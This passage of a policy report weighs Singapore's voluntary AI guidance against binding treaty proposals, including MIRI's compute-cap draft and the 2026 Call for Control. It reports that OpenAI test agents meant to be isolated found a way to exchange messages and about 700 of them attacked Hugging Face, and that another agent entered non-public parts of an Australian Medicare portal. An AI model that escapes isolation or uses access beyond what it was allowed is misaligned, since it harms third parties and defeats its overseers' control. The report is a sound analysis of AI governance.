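This part of the text was soon out of date. Eighteen months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. It also noted that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons. ASEAN can revise a guide at its ministers' next meeting, but a treaty is much harder to amend. If its drafter left frontier risks for later, the treaty might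 not cover them for many years.

### Singapore's preference or ASEAN's habit?

The ASEAN guide may be voluntary for reasons other than Singapore's own voluntary framework. ASEAN works by consensus, so any member could have blocked a stricter text. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* attributes the light-touch approach to regional policymakers' pragmatic view of AI and to large differences in their countries' digital readiness and institutions, without singling out Singapore.

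Governments that work by consensus can still write a binding treaty, but they may have to wait a long time for the most important member to join. In 2002 ASEAN's members signed a treaty on cross-border smoke haze from forest and peat fires. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, didn't ratify it until 2014.

Data protection is a better test, because Singapore's approach there differs from ASEAN's. Singapore has had a binding law on personal data since 2012, and the 2024 guide lists comparable rules in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. Yet ASEAN's 2016 framework on personal data protection creates no legal obligations. ASEAN's habits were enough to produce a non-binding text even though Singapore had a binding law of its own, and they could have done the same for AI whatever Singapore wanted.

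Some of Singapore's neighbours have since adopted binding AI rules at home. *AI rules in South-east Asia* (Feliren, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the mandatory rules for companies in the region included new AI regulations as well as older data laws. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, less than two years after endorsing the voluntary guide. Under that law, the duties of those who supply and use AI systems depend on the risk.

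Vietnam endorsed voluntary guidance abroad while wanting binding rules at home, so the regional text doesn't reliably show what each member prefers, including Singapore. To draft a treaty with strong duties, Singapore would have to prefer binding rules abroad while keeping to guidance at home. ASEAN's AI texts contain no example of a government with that combination of preferences.

Other ASEAN members may have wanted more than Singapore did. At a conference in New Delhi in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He wanted lasting institutions for AI safety across the region, and described an AI safety network that ASEAN had set up under Malaysia's chairmanship. On the same panel, Teo focused on research,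 testing and compatible standards.

Speaking elsewhere on the same day, Teo said she would start ASEAN discussions with "near and present dangers", such as abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks, because her colleagues would lose interest if the discussion felt too theoretical. This is sensible politics, and it suggests that Singapore adjusts its proposals to what other governments will accept. With a more ambitious group, the same habit might produce a stronger text.

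She was also open to some mandatory rules. She said that a family that buys a couch from IKEA relies on the company to have tested it, and that people who use AI can't reasonably be expected to impose safety conditions on their own. She thought policymakers have to work out where to make requirements mandatory and where to rely on industry, perhaps with insurance schemes that reward careful developers, but she didn't say where each approach should apply.

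The two guides are therefore strong evidence that Singapore reuses its own material when it drafts international guidance, but much weaker evidence that it would insist on a voluntary treaty.

### An agreement among scientists

Singapore has also tried to get people from the United States and China, though not their governments, to agree on frontier AI. On 26 April 2025 it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference on AI safety research. The conference produced a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

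A committee of eight researchers drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas that companies, universities and safety institutes had already published. The participants then commented on the draft over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the final version was meant to contain only points of broad agreement.

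The committee included three professors from American universities (Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark) and two from Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin). Other contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Two IMDA officials helped coordinate the writing. All the contributors took part as individuals, and the list includes nobody from a US federal agency or a Chinese ministry, so their participation does not represent any agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

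The priorities fall into three areas. Take a language model that might help someone to make a biological weapon:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways of measuring how much help the model gives and how likely it is that someone would use it.
- **Development** covers ways of building the model so that it doesn't give this help, and of checking that the method worked.
- **Control** covers ways of monitoring the model after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

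Song and colleagues left out research on AI policy, but they looked for what they call areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by cooperating. They compared these to the way Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer should take a specific action, and another is methods of verification. A strict AI treaty would need both, so the scientists were already working on some of its parts.

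However, it is much easier to agree on research than on duties, because a joint study costs each party a little money, while a duty could make one of them lose its lead. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both want to know at what point a model becomes dangerously good at designing viruses. They could fund the same study and accept its answer, but still disagree about whether either of them must hold back a model that passes that point.

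A research agenda can also satisfy participants with different concerns, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, by including them all. Governments negotiating a duty have to choose one threshold and decide who measures it, and each choice leaves someone worse off. The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities, which no one can breach, so a laboratory that ignored them would not have to explain why.

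Still, the exercise may make later negotiations easier. Officials from IMDA, writing in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, hoped that it would give countries a common language for coordinating research and regulation. Diplomats who begin with an agreed meaning of "verification" have one less thing to argue about. (The scientists were more modest, and presented their glossary only as the way they happened to use the terms.)

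### What the 2026 exchange added

Singapore held a second exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and published an updated list in July. Chinese industry played a larger part this time, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. Two other contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. An IMDA official, Lee Wan Sie, joined the steering committee.

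Bengio and colleagues added a fourth research area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them. This area covers how societies can prepare for AI failures, for example by patching hospital software quickly when AI tools uncover many new flaws at once. They also gave more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and to models that recognise when they are being tested.

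Like its predecessor, the 2026 version is about research, and it describes itself as "not a policy document". But some of its priorities are close to what a treaty might cover. One is to define clear red lines for AI systems that can undermine human control. Another is to find ways for outside authorities to learn when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. A third is to develop hardware that would let companies or even states prove that they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and concluded that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. That is an argument for some kind of rules, although they didn't specify any.

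The second addition was a companion report on AI agents, in which Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles that cover conduct as well as research. Companies should test agents before release, protect them against attacks, monitor them while they run and check how groups of them behave together. They should keep records and ensure people can understand, supervise and stop each agent. For an agent that books business trips, the principle of least privilege would mean access to the calendar and the airline account but not the payroll. Traceable identity would let the company identify which agent bought a ticket, and interruptibility would let an employee stop the agent halfway through a purchase.

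Several of these principles resemble the advice in Singapore's own agentic framework, published that January. The overlap doesn't prove copying, because the writers also drew on American, Chinese and European rules and on leading developers' practices. They again produced guidance, which suits a subject where, they say, some practices are well established and others are still research problems.

Incident reporting has been the longest-lasting idea. It was in Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, then in ASEAN's 2025 expansion and the 2026 Consensus, and Wong proposed an international pilot that October. A Singaporean draft treaty would very probably include it, but many others want it too, so its presence would be weak evidence of who drafted the treaty. According to Digital Watch, OECD head Mathias Cormann told the New Delhi conference that transparency and incident reporting were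 the most important safety infrastructure to build.

In her speech at the May exchange, Teo gave a reason Singapore might want more than guidance from other countries. She worried that states were coming to depend on AI systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect, and that they might not learn how a developer decides who gets access. She also said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and a local research group to connect the exchange with the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

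### Compatible standards and joint tests

In much of its other work abroad, Singapore tries to make different countries' rules fit together without changing them. In October 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It matches items in one text to items in the other, so a company that has documented its training data for AI Verify can reuse that work for NIST's framework. IMDA later mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

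The ASEAN expansion takes the same approach, repeatedly advising alignment with NIST, the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to cut business costs and ease trade. It also describes Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit for testing language models, which includes tests from MLCommons, a US-based industry consortium, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

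A mapping helps companies that sell in several countries, but it creates no duty. The United States doesn't have to accept an AI Verify report, and either side can rewrite its framework without asking the other. Mappings are therefore easy to agree on. A treaty built from them would be equally easy to sign, but it would let countries with weak rules keep those rules.

Joint testing requires more of the participants, because they must agree on what to test and how to score it. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by the IMDA officials, describes a challenge Singapore organised in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, China, India, Japan and South Korea tried to provoke bad answers from advanced models in the region's languages. Singapore's AI safety institute also led a 2025 exercise with counterparts from countries including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They put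 more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu.

The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The testers also used AI models to judge the answers, and these agreed with human reviewers to varying degrees. If a treaty required testing before release, and each government tested the same model in its own language with its own judges, one might pass it and another fail it, though both could have followed the treaty. A drafter would have to specify the languages and the scoring, or give an outside body the power to do so.

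## The binding obligations that frontier-risk advocates ask for

Frontier-risk advocates want governments to put legal duties on the companies that build frontier AI, but they disagree about how strict those duties should be. The mildest proposals resemble Singapore's own guidance with penalties added. The strictest would stop most frontier training worldwide and send inspectors into data centres to check compliance.

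### From incident reports to prohibitions

CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect made fairly moderate demands in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly in September. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself.) The groups want an independent authority to make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only in-house. They also want companies to investigate serious incidents and report them quickly and publicly. Singapore has recommended testing and incident reporting to developers since 2024, so a Singaporean drafter would know the subject well and would only have to add the compulsion.

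The same groups want independent auditors to decide what to test and to publish what they find. A duty to test is weak if the company picks the tests. The fictional lender in AI Verify's sample report checked its loan model for gender bias but not for racial bias, and broke no rule. An auditor with power to set the scope could have required both tests.

Licensing goes further than a duty to test, because a company can't release its model until a regulator agrees, even if it has run the tests. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025, suggests that national regulators should license advanced AI systems, audit them and impose severe penalties. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check systems from any country.

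The campaign's central demand is red lines, prohibitions that apply whatever the benefits of crossing them. It endorses no particular list, but its examples include bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people can't immediately shut down. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, who all sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 Singapore Consensus. These five evidently didn't regard that shared research agenda as a substitute for binding rules.

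The campaign asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. That September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, argued that governments should manage AI as they have managed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). But the campaign's organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations three months before that deadline.

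Some developers already set capability thresholds for their own models. OpenAI has said it would halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The three groups want governments to turn the companies' thresholds for self-improvement into a common one that independent experts verify. They also urged more countries to join the Call for Control, the statement led by Norway and Finland that Singapore had endorsed that week.

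Others want to ban the development of superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures for the statement. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

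The statement is one sentence long and includes no number, institution or means of enforcement. That probably helped it attract signatures, because people who would disagree about all three can still sign it. A treaty drafter would have to settle each of them.

### A draft treaty with numbers

The most detailed attempt to do so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

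| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, inspectors' approval and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what frontier models use because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and because better methods keep getting more capability out of each operation. They describe many of their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

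To begin verification, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. It would have to move those chips into declared facilities, register them with a technical body, and update the register at least every 90 days. A university department with three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so someone who stayed below the threshold would find it hard to train a prohibited model in secret.

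The technical body would also monitor chip factories and approve every transfer of chips, with at least 14 days' notice. At the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras and power measurements to check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

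A country that suspected another of hiding a cluster in a warehouse could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's executive council approved, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A country that broke the rules, even one that had never joined the treaty, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware.

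The draft's most unusual feature is that it would also ban or control research that reduces the computation needed for training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. Sixteen H100s could train it in three days. A cap on computation would therefore fail within a few years unless governments also slowed this research.

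This text is very strong on obligation, precision and delegation, but its delegation is lopsided. The executive council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. A challenge inspection of an American site would therefore need American consent. The council could also amend the treaty for every party without asking the others, so two other governments could rewrite Singapore's duties after it joined. Scher and colleagues defend this design because it reflects where power over AI lies, and they leave room for the council to grow. A small state drafting a treaty would probably not copy this part.

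They accept that neither the United States nor China was ready for such an agreement in 2025, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A framework convention followed by protocols could work in much the same way.

### Why advocates distrust voluntary measures

The oldest argument for binding rules is about competition. If a laboratory spends six months on extra safety tests, a rival may overtake it. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A developer might therefore want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first. Binding rules could help by slowing its rivals too, if it trusted the inspectors.

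Advocates also worry that developers control the evidence about their own failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

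OpenAI let these three outside researchers work on its premises for six days and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. The researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they flagged, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI seems to have cooperated well, but it could have refused. Two of the three researchers work at METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR has since argued for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

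The third argument is that AI can cause harm across borders, where national law often doesn't apply. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching Australian healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached personal records. But Australia learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI emailed a public inbox, and the prime minister said the notification had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

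Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent entered the portal on 18 June, OpenAI noticed in mid-August, and it told Australia on 10 September. A duty to report incidents immediately on discovery would have cut about 26 days from the 84 between the agent's entry and OpenAI's report. The other 58 days passed before OpenAI noticed, so shortening that period would have required a duty to monitor agents more closely. Staff at the agency that ran the portal read OpenAI's email on 11 September but didn't alert Australia's cyber intelligence agency until 15 September. A treaty on incident reporting should therefore also require each government to name an office that receives reports and acts on them.

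Singapore could easily be in Australia's position, since it also relies on AI models that foreign companies build. Its law can require the owner of a hospital network to report a break-in, but the owner may know much less about the attack than the developer whose AI agent carried it out.

Both incidents are good evidence for reporting and audit duties, but weaker evidence for a cap on training, because neither caused anything like the harm the cap is meant to prevent. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called that attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Readers who agree will see the incidents as an early sign of something much worse, while others may see computer security failures that companies can fix.

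### The case against binding limits

Singapore's digital ministry has already raised one of the main objections, that the tests aren't ready. Specialists at a meeting described by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, also noted that evaluations don't always measure risk. A law that relied on such tests could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

Scher and colleagues largely agree. They would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation, which inspectors can measure. This avoids relying on unreliable tests of danger, but computation is only an indirect measure of it. The cap would stop a large, harmless translation model unless the technical body granted an exception, and it would allow a small model trained to help design viruses.

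Early rules may also make early mistakes hard to correct. Under the MIRI draft, any training run above 10^22 operations could use only approved methods. If a researcher invented a training method that made models both easier to control and more capable, the technical body might ban further work on it because of the added capability, and lose the improvement in control. Treaties are also hard to end on time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any written condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger has passed.

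Advocates reply that a treaty can include procedures for revising it. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, and the parties would review the whole treaty every three years. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development safely. He would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. These answers are sensible, but they require governments to trust the organisation with a great deal of power. The MIRI draft would also let China or the United States veto any relaxation of the limits, so a rule that both knew to be outdated might survive because one of them gained from it.

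The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. If a cap delayed a model that could have found a new antibiotic, people would die waiting for it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry. Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They add that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it judged safe.

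The case for the cap depends heavily on that 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 10% or more, so estimates that high are common among experts but well short of a consensus. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 could reasonably support incident reporting and reject the cap. The cap could justify large sacrifices if researchers used the pause to learn how to control superintelligence, but it would mostly postpone the danger if they made no progress.

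The draft would also limit liberty by letting American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think an uncontrolled race is more dangerous because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power.

Even a government that wanted the strictest limits might doubt that anyone could verify them. Proposals for AI treaties often rely on chips that can report how their owners use them or on cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these mechanisms aren't yet good enough. The MIRI draft therefore relies at first on people and cameras at declared sites. Hidden sites are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips,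 but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Research is even harder to police, since a small team with ordinary computers might make an important advance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes ways to check compliance with a research ban but leaves open exactly which research should be banned.

Verification also gets harder with time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that as dangerous abilities require less computation, more people can break an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of two rival countries that pause frontier AI. In his model, the pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As stocks of computing power grow, a cheater can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the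 other side less time to respond.

In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Safety research that both carry out and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they are far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need. The MIRI draft offers a partial remedy, because its council could limit the production of AI chips and so slow the growth in computing power that shortens Gan's pause.

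Finally, the states that matter most may stay out. The Red Lines organisers reply that middle powers and campaigners have produced binding treaties, such as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, without the great powers. The landmine example doesn't transfer very well to AI. Each country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer even if the United States doesn't join, but a hundred countries without a frontier laboratory could ban superintelligence without directly restricting any company that might build it. They could still put pressure on those companies by refusing to buy from them or host their data centres, but this would be much weaker than controlling the training itself.

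Scher and colleagues take the objection more seriously. They expect that even a joint American and Chinese halt would fail within a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, so their draft denies AI chips to countries outside the agreement and threatens force against any that try to build superintelligence. This might make smaller states comply, but it can't make the United States and China join, and the agreement depends on both.

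### What a testing toolkit could contribute

Several of these proposals would need the kind of work Singapore already does. Singapore belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) gives guidance to outside evaluators. The Red Lines organisers think the network could help verify a treaty, but it has since refocused on the science of measurement, and China isn't a member.

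The table compares the demands with what a toolkit such as AI Verify could offer if its developers extended it to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

| Demand | What a toolkit could support | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Shared tests and a common report format | A law that requires the tests and sets a pass mark |
| Incident reporting | Checks that a company keeps usable logs | A deadline, a duty to report and an office that acts on reports |
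| Independent audit | Tests that an auditor can repeat | The auditor's right to enter, choose the scope and publish |
| Licensing | Test results for a licence application | A regulator that can refuse |
| Agreed prohibitions | Evidence that a model can do something forbidden | Agreement between governments on what to forbid |
| Capability thresholds that trigger a halt | Measurements to compare with the threshold | The threshold itself and the power to order a halt |
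| Limits on training computation | Very little, since it tests models after training | Chip registers and monitoring of data centres |
| Inspection backed by penalties | A standard procedure for testing a model on site | Access to the site and penalties for refusing it |

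## September 2026: Singapore raises a UN framework convention

Over ten days in September 2026, three of Singapore's leaders talked publicly about arrangements that might give someone the power to enter a laboratory or refuse a licence, which a testing toolkit can't do. They spoke in fairly general terms, and several news reports made their statements sound stronger than they were.

### Teo looks to aviation

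People were already debating how fast AI should advance. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. In a LinkedIn post on 17 September, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with aviation, as she had before. She argued that passengers board aircraft because thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from how companies build the planes to how airports run. AI would in time need "similar set-ups", as Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026).

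Teo described this regime as a future one because the safeguards for advanced AI "are still taking shape" and need more research. For now, she pointed to AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Model Frameworks, none of which can compel a developer to do anything. Her post is consistent with several more years of voluntary guidance followed by law, but she gave no date or event that would mark the change.

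Aviation is still a revealing comparison because its standards are binding but allow exceptions. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. Governments must follow a standard unless they find it impracticable and notify ICAO that their own rules differ. ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its airlines.

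ICAO can't fine anyone, but other governments act on what it finds. In 2015 it publicly flagged significant safety concerns about Thailand's regulator, and later that year the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. An AI body could similarly audit national regulators and leave each country to refuse models from places whose regulators failed. Singapore, which buys its frontier models abroad, would gain a good deal from this, but it would first need its own regulator responsible for frontier AI.

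### What Wong signed

On 21 September the Call for Control appeared on the website of the President of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed it. The list that day had 22 names, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen's for the European Commission, so the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among them.

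The United States and China were not among the signatories. Neither were the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, as Stanciuc noted a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries, probably because he counted Finland twice, as its president and prime minister both signed. Other leaders could still endorse the statement.

The signatories first asked companies developing AI to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks. This is the strongest language in the Call, but it leaves open who would make the testing mandatory. A government could require it by law. A developer could also forbid its own staff to release an untested model, publish that rule as its safety protocol, and say it had done what the signatories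 asked. The wording covers both cases, which may have made it easier for 20 governments to accept.

Governments and regional organisations got a milder request, which was to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Singapore had already done some of this by mapping AI Verify to American and international standards and running joint tests with other countries. It could do the rest without passing a law.

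The last request was for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. Exploring commits them to very little, but the institution could be quite significant, since it would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Someone would have to define those thresholds and determine when a model had passed one.

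If a laboratory trained a model that could design a pandemic virus, the institution would call governments together, but nothing in the Call would let it stop the release. "Enable verification" is also looser than "verify", because a body could enable verification by publishing test methods and lending experts to national regulators, without inspecting a data centre.

Some press descriptions of the Call were firmer than its text. According to Garekar, it demands binding international government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation, but the Call doesn't contain the word "binding" or any criticism of self-regulation. Stanciuc wrote that the proposed institution would verify compliance. Each paraphrase is defensible, since "mandatory" suggests a law and verification normally means checking compliance. But a reader who relied on them would think that Wong had endorsed a binding regime,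 when he had endorsed a political statement that creates no legal duty for anyone, including Singapore.

Still, Wong signed a text that uses the word "mandatory", while none of Singapore's own frameworks makes testing before release mandatory. But Norway and Finland led the statement, and signing it required almost nothing of Singapore. Wong's own post on 22 September was about keeping AI under human control and finding "practical ways to build common ground and bring more countries along", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Singapore would probably accept a testing duty drafted by another government, but it is much less clear whether it would draft one itself.

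### Balakrishnan in New York

On 25 September, four days after the Call appeared, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked whether the world needs a UN convention on AI. He was speaking with Kevin Rudd at the Asia Society. He said he was no "doomsdayer" but thought the risks were very high. IANS reported him as saying that anyone who claimed absolute control of an AI's kill switch, even its creator, was "fooling you".

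The two precedents Balakrishnan cited, the law of the sea and climate treaties, differ greatly in strength. The 1982 law of the sea convention has 320 articles and nine annexes, and it sends many disputes to compulsory arbitration or a court. The 1992 climate convention, a framework convention, is much shorter. Negotiating rules as detailed as those in the law of the sea convention would take years (that conference took nine). A treaty modelled on the climate convention could be agreed fairly soon, with little in it. Balakrishnan offered both as examples of difficult but necessary negotiations, and IANS did not report that he preferred either.

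At the General Assembly the next day he was more specific, saying states should "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In the headline of Garekar's Straits Times report, Singapore "proposes" the convention. The headline of CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) used the same verb but left out the word "convention", and a framework need not be a treaty. IANS described Singapore as "urging" a convention.

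A state that proposes a treaty normally asks others to act, for instance by tabling a resolution that opens negotiations. Balakrishnan only asked them to consider a convention as one of several options, and he didn't list the others. Still, he raised the idea deliberately, in Singapore's national statement, and gave the convention a formal name. Ministers often raise an idea to find out who else likes it before their government puts any effort into it.

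Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used his own UN address to call for a common international legal framework for AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. If negotiations open, Singapore may have to compete with other countries to draft the treaty.

The speech went further than the Call on some points and less far on others.

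| Subject | Balakrishnan's UN speech | The Call for Control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Called for rigorous testing | Mandatory, within companies' safety protocols |
| Limits on autonomous systems | "We need clear limits" | Human control as a principle, without specific limits |
| A new institution | "We may also need" one | States should explore creating one |
| A convention | States should explore the idea | Not mentioned |
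| A halt to AI development | Too late to call for one | Not mentioned |

Balakrishnan was firmer about what the safeguards should do than about their legal form. He said the world needs limits and ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave, but only that it may need an institution. This fits a government that has clear views on AI safety practice after seven years of writing guidance, but hasn't decided how much of that practice should become law.

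Balakrishnan compared the institution to the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He cited the IAEA for "setting common technical standards", a much gentler function than the inspections of nuclear sites that advocates of strict rules like to cite. The name he gave the convention might suggest something stricter, since "safeguards" is the IAEA's term for the inspections and accounting that show whether a country has diverted nuclear material. But he also applied the word to AI much more loosely, in a passage about brakes, seat belts and traffic lights, so he may not have intended the IAEA's meaning.

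### No halt, but perhaps some stops

Balakrishnan rejected a halt on both days. In his UN speech he said it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and "the huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models. At the Asia Society he had also said he didn't believe in a halt. An agreement between the United States and China to halt might remove the first objection but not the second, so a Singaporean draft is unlikely to contain anything like the training cap that some frontier-risk advocates want.

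Balakrishnan's safeguards could still stop particular systems. Suppose a treaty required rigorous testing before release, and a model turned out to be very good at breaking into power grids. If the treaty let the developer release it anyway, the test would only have produced information. A treaty that made the developer fix the problem first would in effect halt that model until it was fixed. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that rules "do not stop us or slow us down", which is true of some rules but would not be true of a requirement like this.

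The limits he wanted seem to concern what AI systems may do once they exist. He asked whether his audience would want the nuclear button in the hands of a human being or an AI. A ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons would restrict how AI is used but leave laboratories free to train any model they liked. A treaty could include several such bans without affecting the pace of development. They would offer much less protection against a model that escaped its developer's control during testing, before anyone had decided how to use it.

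### Why a small state might want binding rules

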